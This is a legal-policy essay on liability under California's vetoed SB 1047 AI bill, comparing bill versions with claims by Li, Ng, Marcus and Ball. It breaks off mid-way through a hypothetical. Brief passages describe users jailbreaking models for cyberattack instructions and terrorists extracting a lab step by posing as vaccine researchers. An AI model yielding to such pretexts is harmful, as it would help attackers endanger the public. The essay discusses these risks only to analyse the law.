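# Misreadings of who would have been liable, and for what, under California's SB 1047

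## What SB 1047 would have required

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It would have required the companies that train such models to take reasonable care against catastrophes the models might cause or help others to cause, and it would have let the state's Attorney General sue companies that failed to do so. The Legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, so no developer had to comply with it and no court interpreted it.

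Much of the public dispute over SB 1047 was about who would have been liable, and for what, when somebody used a model to do harm. In June the California Chamber of Commerce warned that developers faced liability for failing to foresee and block "any harmful use of their models by others". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) prints this warning but also criticizes the "misconception" around the bill. On the day of the veto, the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described a much narrower liability, reporting that the Attorney General could have held developers liable for harm from models "they directly control". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, partly because the bill changed a good deal between June and September.

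### Authors, sponsors and votes

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, with Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern as coauthors. In Sacramento, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that bring it to a legislator or campaign for it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

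The Senate first passed the bill on May 21 by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki.

### Which developers it covered

The bill applied to "covered models". Its final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), is the enrolled text of September 3, which both houses passed and sent to the governor. In that version, a model was covered if its training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used computing power costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the first threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model then in existence.

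Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on additional data, would also have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have updated the two computing thresholds by regulation. The agency could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have been adjusted only for inflation unless the Legislature acted.

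The "developer" was whoever performed the initial training, or whoever fine-tuned past those thresholds. Start-ups that built products on somebody else's model and hobbyists who downloaded one were not developers. The original developer therefore stayed responsible for a modified model until somebody else had done a great deal of further training. The Assembly committee doubted that this was workable. Leaked and perhaps unreliable figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), while OpenAI's guidance implied that fine-tuning on some 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million, could begin to change a model's behavior. Yet the original developer stayed responsible until fine-tuning had used nearly a third of the original computing power. The committee's remedy was to let regulators change the threshold later.

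The bill's duties also extended to "covered model derivatives". These were unmodified copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, copies altered by means other than fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned below the threshold for a new model. The fine-tuning clause is oddly drafted. It covers copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 fits neither this clause nor the definition of a new covered model. The drafters almost certainly did not intend that result. They told courts to construe the act liberally, and they separately required developers to assess the risks of "post-training modifications", a term that included fine-tuning of any size. A developer could still have argued from the literal definition that such a copy was not a derivative.

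### What those developers had to do

Before training began, the developer had to put cybersecurity protections in place, be able to shut down the model and any copies the developer controlled, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out the developer's tests and safeguards, and the conditions that would trigger a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer then had to publish a redacted copy and give the Attorney General the full one on request.

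Before releasing a model or using it commercially, the developer would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", the bill's term for mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million or comparably grave harm, through means such as biological weapons or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would also have had to keep its test results and take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, send the Attorney General annual statements of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

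Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had their own duties, mainly to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not give liability for misuse as a reason for his veto. He described the bill as one that would make developers and computing providers adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, and he objected to how it chose its targets. He argued that by covering only the most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also faulted it for applying stringent standards to even the basic functions of large systems, without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions, or with sensitive data. He wanted any such law to rest on an empirical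 analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

Newsom's veto message did not use the words "liability" or "misuse", or complain that developers would be held responsible for what other people did with their models. A reader may suspect that fear of lawsuits lay behind his worry about curtailing innovation, but he did not write that. He favored strong enforcement, calling for "severe consequences for bad actors" that were clear and enforceable. Wiener replied that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Neither statement supports the idea that Newsom vetoed the bill because it made developers liable for all misuse.

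### Negligence, strict liability and tort law

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever wronged them for compensation. It covers car crashes, botched operations and exploding bottles, and it applies to AI companies as it does to anyone else, with or without a statute about AI.

Negligence is the most common tort. The injured person has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation, and caused an actual injury as a result. A driver who hits a cyclist while sober, attentive and within the speed limit is usually not negligent, in which case the injured cyclist cannot recover damages from the driver for negligence.

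Under strict liability, a company that blasts rock with dynamite generally has to pay for the damage next door, however careful it was. If SB 1047 had imposed strict liability for harms done with AI models, a plaintiff would have needed to show only that the model had played the necessary part in the harm. Under a negligence standard, the plaintiff must also show that the developer was careless, which is often the hardest thing to prove.

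The enrolled text held developers to a standard of reasonable care, a term from negligence law, in their main safety duties. It listed four considerations for judging that care, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks.

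Two parts of the bill fit the label less well. The filing and publication duties applied regardless of care, so a developer that missed the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident would have broken the rule however careful it had otherwise been. The ban on release applied "if there is an unreasonable risk", which refers to the risk itself and not to the developer's care in looking for it. A diligent developer could have tested properly, missed something and so broken the ban. That is the closest the safety provisions came to strict liability, but a court would still have had to find that the risk was unreasonable, and proof of harm alone would not have settled that question.

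### From duty to plaintiff

A developer would have been liable under the bill only if it had a duty, it violated that duty, the violation had a consequence, there was a remedy, and the plaintiff was entitled to seek that remedy. Most of the confusion about SB 1047 comes from overlooking one of these conditions.

If a stranger had downloaded a covered model and used it to black out a region's power grid, at a cost of $600 million, the blackout alone would not have put the developer in violation. The developer would have had duties because it trained a covered model, but the Attorney General would have had to show that it broke one of them, for example by skipping the required tests, adopting safeguards that fell short of reasonable care, or releasing the model despite an unreasonable risk.

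The enrolled text tied its largest civil penalty (money paid to the state) to "a violation that causes" death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or that amounts to an imminent threat to public safety. The violation itself had to cause the harm or amount to the threat, so showing that a model was involved would not have been enough. If an attacker would have succeeded just as easily had the developer done everything the bill required, the Attorney General's case for that penalty would have been weak. The wording for other remedies, including court orders and damages, did not include that condition.

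Under the enrolled text, only the Attorney General could have sued over violations of the safety duties. The bill gave private persons no right to sue over violations (a "private right of action"), except that employees could have asked a court for an order against retaliation for reporting problems. The power company in the example therefore could not have sued under SB 1047. It could have sued the developer for negligence, as it could have without the bill, because the text preserved rights and remedies under other law. Whether it won would have depended on tort law.

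### The versions that matter

The California Legislature amended the bill ten times between its introduction and final passage, and the amendments changed several of these links. Early versions contained a "limited duty exemption", which freed a developer from most duties if it could determine that its model had no "hazardous capability" and would not come close to having one. Developers could make this determination before training. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. The Assembly committee also found the arrangement confusing and removed it. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at its June 18 hearing, according to the transcript published by CalMatters, and they appeared in print two days later.

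According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, that committee left it to Wiener to restructure enforcement with the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which passed the bill on July 2.

| Text | Harm and enforcement |
|---|---|
| May 16 | The version that the Senate passed. It had no cost threshold, and to be exempt a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. |
| June 5 | Added the $100 million threshold and replaced that phrase with "provide reasonable assurance". A civil penalty did not depend on actual harm. |
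| June 20 | Abolished the exemption, defined critical harm directly, and added mass casualties to the cyberattack and autonomous-crime harms. |
| July 3 | First print after the Assembly Judiciary Committee, with which Wiener had agreed to restructure enforcement, passed the bill. |
| August 19 and 22 | By the second of these prints, "reasonable care" had replaced "reasonable assurance", "materially enabled" had replaced "enabled", and the largest civil penalty required harm or an imminent threat. |
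| September 3 (enrolled) | No change to harm or enforcement after August 22. |

Commentators knew that the bill might still change. The law firm Orrick (2024) warned clients in its July 19 summary that further amendments might follow. A critic who complained in June that developers had to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety was quoting the bill, but by September that complaint was out of date.

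A fair assessment therefore compares each claim with two versions of the bill, since a claim can be right about one and wrong about the other. The version in print on the day the speaker made the claim shows whether the speaker had read the bill correctly. The enrolled version shows whether the claim was true of the bill that reached the governor.

The Los Angeles Times' sentence about models that developers "directly control" appeared on the day of the veto, so it only needs to be compared with the enrolled text. Under that text, control would have limited which copies a developer had to protect from intruders, include in its incident reports, and be able to shut down. But the duty to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks applied to covered models and covered model derivatives with no such limit. A developer that published its model for anyone to download would still have had that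 duty after losing control of the copies.

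## Fei-Fei Li's claim that misuse would make the original developer liable

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made one of the broadest claims about the bill in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, an opinion article that Fortune published on August 6, 2024. Li (2024) wrote that when somebody misuses a model, the bill "holds liable the party responsible and the original developer". She argued that no developer, least of all "budding coders and entrepreneurs", can predict every use of a model, and that developers would respond by pulling back.

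Her sentence does not limit liability to harm above a certain level or to cases where the developer did something wrong. Taken literally, it means that if a scammer used a model to defraud one person, both the scammer and the company that trained the model would be liable under SB 1047.

This reading fits poorly with Li's complaint, in the same article, that the bill "does not address the potential harms of AI advancement, including bias and deepfakes". Making a fake sexual image of a classmate is a misuse of a model, so a bill that made developers liable for all misuse would have covered it. Li may have meant only that the bill had no rules aimed at deepfakes, but in that case her claim about liability was too broad.

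She also objected that the bill's shutdown requirement, which she called a "kill switch", would scare people away from building on open models, because someone might delete the software they relied on. She argued that the bill would hurt universities too, because their students and researchers depend on those models.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who favored the bill, replied to Li's sentence in an open letter, writing that the bill "does not require predicting every use". He wrote that developers had to think about specific critical harms, such as mass casualties, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and models "autonomously committing serious felonies". They had to implement only "reasonable safeguards" against those harms, he argued, and companies had already promised much of this in voluntary commitments at the White House and in Seoul. He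 added that companies able to spend $100 million on training a model are hardly the "little tech" that Li wanted to protect.

### The text they were arguing about

Li was writing about the July 3 version of the bill. LegiScan, a website that tracks legislation, lists no newer version until August 19 (*Bill Texts*, 2024). When Li's article appeared, the bill was waiting in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which had scheduled a hearing for the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). Marcus's phrase "reasonable safeguards" also comes from the July 3 text.

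Marcus was right on the main point, but his summary was slightly out of date and slightly understated the bill's reach. The June 20 version covered crimes that a model commits "autonomously" and that amount to serious felonies, but the July 3 version had already replaced that wording with something broader. His list of examples left out the catch-all at the end of the definition. Developers had to implement safeguards, but they also could not release a model while it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

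Marcus thought the kill switch requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. The July 3 text mostly supports this reading. It required a shutdown capability for derivatives "controlled by a developer", and unmodified copies counted as derivatives. But it also listed "a covered model" without that limit, so Li's worry had some basis in the wording. The enrolled text added the limit to covered models too.

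The first half of Li's sentence, about "the party responsible", has attracted less notice, but it is also wrong. The only acts that the July 3 text made unlawful were a developer's failure to meet its duties on safety, pricing or whistleblowers, and a computing-cluster operator's failure to meet its own. A person who used a model to defraud or attack somebody would have faced prosecution and lawsuits under other laws, just as they would without the bill. An earlier version had required developers to make harmful actions traceable to "any user responsible", but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection deleted those words in June.

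Li was closer to right on one point. Both the July 3 text and the enrolled text voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability to somebody else in exchange for access to its products. A developer could not have used its terms of service to make users bear its liability under the bill. But the provision covered only liability for violating the bill's own requirements, so it did not make a developer liable if it had violated none of them.

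### What counted as a critical harm

The bill's safety duties all concerned critical harm, so a developer would have had no safety duty under the bill to prevent other kinds of harm from misuse. Li's claim therefore depends first on how broadly the bill defined critical harm.

Section 22602(g)(1) defined "critical harm". The harm had to be "caused or materially enabled" ("caused or enabled" in the July 3 text) by a covered model or covered model derivative. It also had to fit one of four descriptions, each with its own measure of severity. The table summarizes the enrolled text and notes where the July 3 text differed.

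| Kind of harm | How severe it had to be | Difference in the July 3 text |
|---|---|---|
| Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Mass casualties | None |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions for it | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | Covered only a model that gave precise instructions |
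| Criminal conduct by a model acting with limited human oversight | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | None |
| Other grave harms to public safety and security | Comparable to the harms above | None |

The weapons provision required mass casualties and set no dollar threshold. If terrorists used a model to make a nerve agent and contaminated a port, causing $2 billion in damage but no injuries, the attack would not have met this definition, though it might have come under the catch-all. The same goes for a weapon that police seized before anyone used it. Releasing a model that could teach people to make such weapons could still have been unlawful, because the developer's duties concerned the risk of critical harm, whether or not the harm occurred.

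For cyberattacks, the target mattered as much as the cost. The bill defined "critical infrastructure" as physical or digital systems and facilities whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on security, the economy, health or safety in California. Power grids, water systems and hospital networks would normally qualify, but a film studio or a chain of shoe shops would not, even if an attack cost it more than $500 million.

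The model's role in the cyberattack also mattered, and the drafters revised this requirement twice. In the June 20 version, any sufficiently damaging cyberattack on critical infrastructure counted if a model had caused or enabled it. The July 3 version required the model to have provided "precise instructions". That left out attacks a model carried out itself, arguably the more alarming case, and the August amendments added models "conducting" an attack.

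The provision on criminal conduct applied only when a model acted with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and its conduct resulted in death, serious injury, or damage to or loss of property. If a human had done the same thing, it also had to be a crime under California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or helping or soliciting somebody else to commit such a crime. The total harm had to reach mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

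This part of the definition changed most over the summer. The June 5 version covered a model that "autonomously" broke the Penal Code and hurt people or property. The June 20 version limited this to serious or violent felonies. The July 3 version dropped that limit and replaced "autonomously" with "limited human oversight". The new wording widened the provision, because a model that a human checks once a day is arguably not autonomous but does act with limited oversight.

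The catch-all covered other grave harms, but only those to "public safety and security" that were as severe as the rest. It was the only part of the definition that didn't specify a weapon, target or type of conduct.

So $500 million of damage was not a critical harm by itself. The figure appears in only two of the four descriptions, and in both the harm must also be of a specified kind. The bill's supporters often dropped this condition. Zvi Mowshowitz's sympathetic and detailed *Guide to SB 1047* summarized critical harm as $500 million in damages from related incidents, or mass casualties. The Assembly committee wrote of "mass casualties or massive economic damages" in one passage of its analysis, although elsewhere it added "as specified". The shorthand is harmless for most purposes, but it makes the bill look broader than it was.

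### Four cases of misuse

Four invented cases show how this would have worked. In each, someone other than the developer misuses a covered model, so the developer would be liable if Li's claim were correct.

**A $2 million phishing fraud.** A criminal uses the model to write emails that trick company bookkeepers into sending him $2 million. Many people would call this a cyberattack, but the companies are not critical infrastructure, and the loss is 0.4 percent of the $500 million threshold. Even if one of the victims were a water company, the loss would be far too small. A person runs the scheme, so it is not a crime by a loosely supervised model, and the harm is not comparable to mass casualties.

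The fraud is therefore not a critical harm, and the developer would have had no duty under the bill to prevent it. A developer could have owed a penalty for a harm this small only if it had broken one of its duties. The bill would not have changed the companies' ordinary right to sue for negligence.

This case is the most direct answer to Li's claim, because most misuse of AI models resembles it. People use models to cheat in exams, write spam, harass their neighbors and steal modest sums. None of this came close to meeting the bill's definition in either the July or the September version.

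If a man used an AI model to make a realistic sexual video of his former partner and sent it to her colleagues, SB 1047 would not have required the model's developer to prevent it. She may lose her job and suffer for years, and what he did may well be a crime, but the harm falls on one person and is not comparable to a biological attack. In 2024 the image or video generator would probably not have been a covered model anyway, since a developer could train a good one for much less than $100 million.

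Crouse (2024), in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, reported that eight California members of Congress objected that the bill largely ignored non-consensual deepfakes and misinformation. A bill that largely ignored deepfakes could not also have made developers liable for every misuse of their models, yet Li made both complaints in the same article.

A human-run fraud ring that takes $600 million is a harder case, because the loss passes the threshold. Suppose a hundred people in several call centers spend two years choosing elderly victims, phoning them, and persuading them to transfer their savings. They use the model to write scripts, translate, and imitate relatives' voices.

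The scheme would be a critical harm under the shorthand version of the definition, but probably not under the actual one. The victims' savings are not critical infrastructure, and the model is not acting with limited human oversight because people direct the scheme at every stage.

The Attorney General could still have invoked the catch-all, arguing that $600 million of stolen savings is at least as severe as $500 million of damage to a utility. The developer would have had two good replies. First, fraud against individuals harms their finances, and it is somewhat of a stretch to call that a grave harm to "public safety and security". Second, if the catch-all covered any loss above $500 million, the drafters would have had no reason to limit the other provisions to critical infrastructure and loosely supervised models, and courts generally avoid readings that make parts of a statute pointless.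 The developer would probably have won this argument.

The answer changes if the ring replaces its staff with AI agents that find the victims, make the calls and move the money while their owners check on them occasionally. The model is then acting with limited human oversight. Fraud is a Penal Code crime that requires intent, and the provision mentions "property loss", so the same $600 million theft could be a critical harm. Under the June 20 version it probably would not have been, because California's lists of serious and violent felonies leave out ordinary theft and fraud.

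Even then, it would be unclear whether stolen money counted toward the threshold of $500 million of "damage". A developer could have argued that stolen money changes hands without being damaged, and the provision gives this argument some support by mentioning "property damage" and "property loss" separately. A court required to construe the act liberally would probably have counted the money anyway. It is also unclear whether thefts by many copies of the same model, working for unrelated criminals, would have been added together. The text covered a "series" of cyberattacks, but the provision on criminal conduct did not use that word.

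If attackers used the model to shut down part of California's power grid, causing $700 million in damage but no deaths, the target would be critical infrastructure and the damage would be above the threshold. The remaining question would be what part the model played in the attack.

If the model found a flaw in the grid's control software and wrote the commands to exploit it, it gave precise instructions, and the attack is a critical harm under both texts. Correcting the attackers' English or explaining in general terms how substations work would not count as giving precise instructions. If the model carried out the attack itself, the enrolled text clearly covered the attack. The July 3 text covered it only if the attackers had left the model largely unsupervised, since that text included crimes by loosely supervised models, or if a court had accepted the attack under the catch-all.

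This is the only one of the four cases in which strangers' misuse clearly leads to the kind of harm the bill was about, but the attack alone would not have made the developer liable. As with the $600 million blackout discussed earlier, the Attorney General would have had to prove that the developer broke one of its duties, most of which required only reasonable care. The July wording was "reasonable assurance", "reasonable safeguards" and "reasonable measures", so under that version too, a developer could have met every requirement and still had its model misused.

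Li would have been right to say that SB 1047 could make a developer liable for a catastrophe that someone else caused. That was one of the bill's main purposes. It was also a real change for the few companies able to train a covered model, and it is reasonable to worry that they would have become more cautious about releasing models, which would have hurt the smaller developers who build on them. But Li's article was about misuse in general and about beginners and entrepreneurs, few of whom could have trained a model large enough to make them "developers" under the bill.

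Dean Ball, another critic, made a much more accurate comparison than Li's. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, a Hyperdimensional essay on the August amendments, he asked readers to imagine a law from the time of the first Macintosh that made computer manufacturers responsible for "any major harm accomplished using a computer". His comparison is limited to major harm, as the bill was, but it still omits the requirement that the developer had done something wrong.

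### What the definition left unclear

Ball objected more specifically to the phrase "precise instructions". He pointed out that critical harm included providing precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and argued that users could jailbreak nearly every current model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards) to get them, depending on how one defines the phrase. Courts would have decided what counted as precise, and Ball thought that process was inherently unpredictable.

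He was right that the bill did not define "precise instructions." The phrase could mean only instructions that an attacker could follow step by step against a particular target, or it could include a general recipe for breaking into industrial control systems. On the broader reading, a great many models would give precise instructions to anybody who pushed them a little.

But Ball left out the other half of the provision. The critical harm was mass casualties or $500 million of damage "resulting from" an attack for which a model had given precise instructions. If a chatbot explained to a teenager how to attack a water plant, it would have caused no critical harm if the teenager did nothing, or tried and failed.

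The objection has more force against the duties that applied before a release, when a developer had to assess whether its model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. If a model's instructions did not have to be very precise to count, the developer would have had to worry about almost any model that can write code. But it would still have had to ask whether the instructions would make a $500 million attack materially more likely to succeed, and the bill excluded harms from information that ordinary people could reasonably find elsewhere. The difficult cases would have been models that gave attackers real but modest help, which the developer would have had to judge without knowing how a court would see them.

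The catch-all was more open to dispute. When a general phrase follows a list, courts often limit it to things of the same type as those on the list. A developer would have used this rule to argue that the catch-all covered only disasters resembling weapons attacks, infrastructure attacks and large-scale crimes. The Attorney General would have replied that the catch-all required comparable "severity", not comparable type, and that courts had to construe the act liberally.

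If somebody used a model to fake an emergency broadcast and hundreds of people died in the panic, that would surely be a grave harm to public safety. If the fake broadcast instead set off a run on a bank and wiped out $3 billion of its shareholders' money, it is much less clear that public safety and security would have suffered, even though the loss is six times the $500 million figure in the other provisions.

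Li's point that nobody can predict every use of a model has some force. Developers would have had to report each year on the nature and magnitude of the critical harms that their models might reasonably cause, and the definition of critical harm included a catch-all as well as a list. But the catch-all covered only harms as severe as the listed ones, so developers would not have had to foresee every way a user might misuse a model.

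"Mass casualties" was the least defined of the bill's important terms. The bill gave no number and did not specify whether injured people counted, though "casualties" ordinarily includes the wounded. Emergency planners call an event a mass casualty incident when the victims overwhelm local medical services, and in a rural county as few as a dozen victims might be enough.

In June the Assembly committee criticized an earlier exemption because the bill might not cover a robot that "goes on a stabbing spree", since the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. The committee apparently thought the bill should cover such a case, and its amendments narrowed the exemption. They also added "mass casualties" as an alternative to the $500 million threshold, which a stabbing spree would almost certainly not have met. But if the robot stabbed nine people and killed three of them, it would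 have been unclear whether that counted as mass casualties. Wiener's next bill on the subject set a numerical threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion of damage, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

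## Andrew Ng's comparison of AI models with electric motors

Two months before Li's article, the computer scientist Andrew Ng made a more careful claim about the bill, then illustrated it with a less careful comparison. Unlike Li, he mentioned how large the harm had to be. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, published in the June 5 issue of The Batch, the newsletter of the online AI education company he founded, DeepLearning.AI, Ng (2024) objected that the bill's "hazardous capability" designation might make builders of large models "potentially liable" if somebody used a model to exceed the bill's definition of harm, "such as causing $500 million in damage". He called this "practically impossible for any AI builder to ensure".

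Ng then compared AI models with electric motors, which people put into blenders, electric cars, dialysis machines and guided bombs. He asked readers to imagine a law under which, "if anyone uses a motor in a harmful way, the motor manufacturer is liable". He argued that manufacturers would close or make motors too small to be useful, and everyone would lose blenders and dialysis machines as well as guided bombs. He concluded that safety depends on the application, and that legislators should regulate applications, not the underlying technology.

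Ng's imaginary law leaves out two parts of the bill. It has no minimum level of harm, so it would cover a burglary committed with an electric drill, although Ng had given the $500 million figure a few sentences earlier. It also makes the manufacturer liable however carefully the company designed, tested and sold the motor. SB 1047 would have resembled Ng's law only if harm alone made a developer liable. If liability depended on the developer's carelessness, the comparison omits the most important condition.

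### Hazardous capabilities and reasonable assurance

Ng's letter appeared on the same day as a new version of the bill, so he was probably working from the May 16 version. In the California Legislature's June 5 text, a model had a hazardous capability if people could use it to enable one of the listed catastrophes in a way that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model. Building or releasing a model with a hazardous capability did not in itself violate the bill, but the developer could not claim the limited duty exemption and so had to take the bill's precautions.

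The definition compared a covered model with whatever else an attacker might use, including smaller models. Hundreds of companies sell motors that would work in a guided bomb. A law on motors with the same test would therefore have applied only to manufacturers whose enormous motors made such bombs much easier to build than the alternatives did.

The wording that best supports Ng is in section 22603(d). Before releasing a non-exempt model, a developer had to implement "reasonable safeguards" to "prevent an individual from being able to use the hazardous capabilities" to cause a critical harm. Read alone, "prevent" suggests that a single successful attack would have put the developer in breach, but safeguards can be reasonable even if a skilled attacker defeats them. The same section also told developers not to release a model if an "unreasonable risk" of such misuse remained. That rule would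 have been redundant if any successful misuse already put the developer in breach.

Other parts of the text required "reasonable assurance". A developer needed it to claim the exemption, and its safety protocol had to provide it, either that the developer would not produce a hazardous model or that its safeguards would prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The June 5 amendments specified that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". That definition contradicts Ng's complaint that developers had to ensure the impossible, but he may not have seen it. The May text still had the phrase "reasonably exclude the possibility", and a reader who is not a lawyer could easily take "exclude" to mean near-certainty.

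The June text also forgave some mistakes, which would have been pointless in a law that made developers liable for every harm. A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met its other duties. A claim was unreasonable if the developer ignored reasonably foreseeable risks, including any that the developer of a comparable model, the National Institute of Standards and Technology or certain other expert bodies had already identified by the time of release.

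The Attorney General could bring a case only after finding that somebody was "violating this chapter", and a developer did not violate the chapter merely because its model played a part in a catastrophe. The June text even allowed a civil penalty when nobody had been harmed. Under the law in Ng's comparison, by contrast, a motor manufacturer would be liable for harm without having broken any rule. His words "may" and "potentially" leave room for a requirement that the developer had done something wrong, but the motor comparison does not.

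People who favored the bill sometimes encouraged Ng's reading. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the analysis for the June 18 hearing, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the original developer as "responsible for guaranteeing the safety" of a model that others had lightly fine-tuned, although the bill's text required no guarantee.

In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, Marcus replied to Ng the day after the letter and made the same mistake. He correctly described the bill as asking companies to take "reasonable measures" and to test their products, but then asked why open-source developers should be exempt if they could not "certify that their wares won't cause massive harm", which is closer to Ng's description of the bill than to the bill itself.

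Marcus preferred a comparison with explosives, because governments regulate how companies make and distribute them and who may buy them. This comparison does include a duty of care, but it gives less weight to Ng's point that people use general-purpose technology mostly for harmless things, since most people don't think of dynamite that way.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Assurance is about how confident the developer can be in the result, while care is about how the developer behaved. If a developer ran every sensible test and still could not tell whether its model would help a terrorist, it would have taken reasonable care but might not have had reasonable assurance.

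Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, makes a similar comparison. Brookings says reasonable assurance probably required more of developers, but reasonable care has hundreds of years of legal precedent. It expected the change to reasonable care to reduce safety rigor but increase legal certainty.

The California Legislature's enrolled text uses the new phrase, "reasonable care", in the two duties that matter most for Ng's claim. Under section 22603(a)(8), a developer preparing to train a model would have had to "take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks of critical harm. Under section 22603(b)(3), before releasing the model, it would have had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" to keep the model and its derivatives from causing or materially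 enabling a critical harm. The second duty has a higher aim, since it concerns preventing the harm itself rather than only unreasonable risks of it. But both duties required only reasonable care, so a developer could have met them even if its measures failed.

The ban on release in section 22603(c) depended on whether the risk was unreasonable, not on how much care the developer took. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned summary by supporters of the bill, explains an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". This is circular, but courts have other guidance on what counts as unreasonable.

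American lawyers often explain the idea with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor. A person should take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It saves $50 million on average, so a developer that leaves it out is careless. If it only cut the chance from 0.01 percent to 0.005 percent, it would save $500,000 on average, and a developer could reasonably leave it out.

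Juries seldom do this calculation, and nobody could have estimated P for a new AI model this precisely. But under the formula, even a small probability justifies expensive precautions when the possible loss is enormous, so reasonable care would not have been a light duty under SB 1047. Courts can also consider what the public would lose if the defendant gave up the activity. Ng's argument that good uses of AI vastly outnumber bad ones would therefore have been relevant to deciding whether a risk was unreasonable.

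Section 22606(b) of the enrolled text listed four considerations for judging reasonable care, ranging from the quality of the developer's safety protocol to the rigor of its risk management. All four concerned what the developer did, not the amount of damage.

The June 5 text contained an earlier, five-entry version of this list. It was only a guide for drafting model jury instructions, which California's Judicial Council could have adopted or ignored. One consideration was how well a developer had measured its risks "given the state-of-the-art", a phrase that is not in the enrolled text. Without that phrase, a developer would have had to rely on the general rule that courts judge care by what people could have known at the time.

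Because the four considerations were not conclusive, a developer could not have won just by showing that its protocol was as good as everyone else's. Courts treat industry practice similarly in ordinary negligence cases, because a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about, although few owners supplied radios then.

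### One attack and two developers

Suppose that terrorists release an engineered virus that kills 5,000 people. They could not produce enough of it until an AI model explained a laboratory step that ordinary people could not have found described elsewhere. They got the explanation by pretending their questions were for work on a vaccine. Suppose also that there are two versions of this attack, one using a covered model from a company called Alder and the other using one from a company called Birch.

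Alder hired biologists to test its model, including fine-tuned copies, and found that it could help with some steps in making a weapon. The company added filters to block such requests, tested the model again, judged the remaining risk to be small, recorded all of this and released the model. Its protocol was as thorough as its rivals'. Birch copied its protocol from a template, skipped the biology tests to meet a launch date and released its model without filters.

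Ng's motor law would treat the two companies identically, because both made a product that somebody used to kill people. Under the enrolled text, the Attorney General would have had to show that each part of the case was more likely true than not. The Attorney General could easily have proved that each company had developed a covered model and that people had died, but would also have had to prove a violation and, for the largest civil penalty, that the violation caused the deaths.

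Birch's violations would have been easy to prove. Section 22603(b) required developers to assess their models before release and keep the test results, and Birch would have had none for biology. All four considerations in section 22606(b) would also have counted against any claim that Birch took reasonable care.

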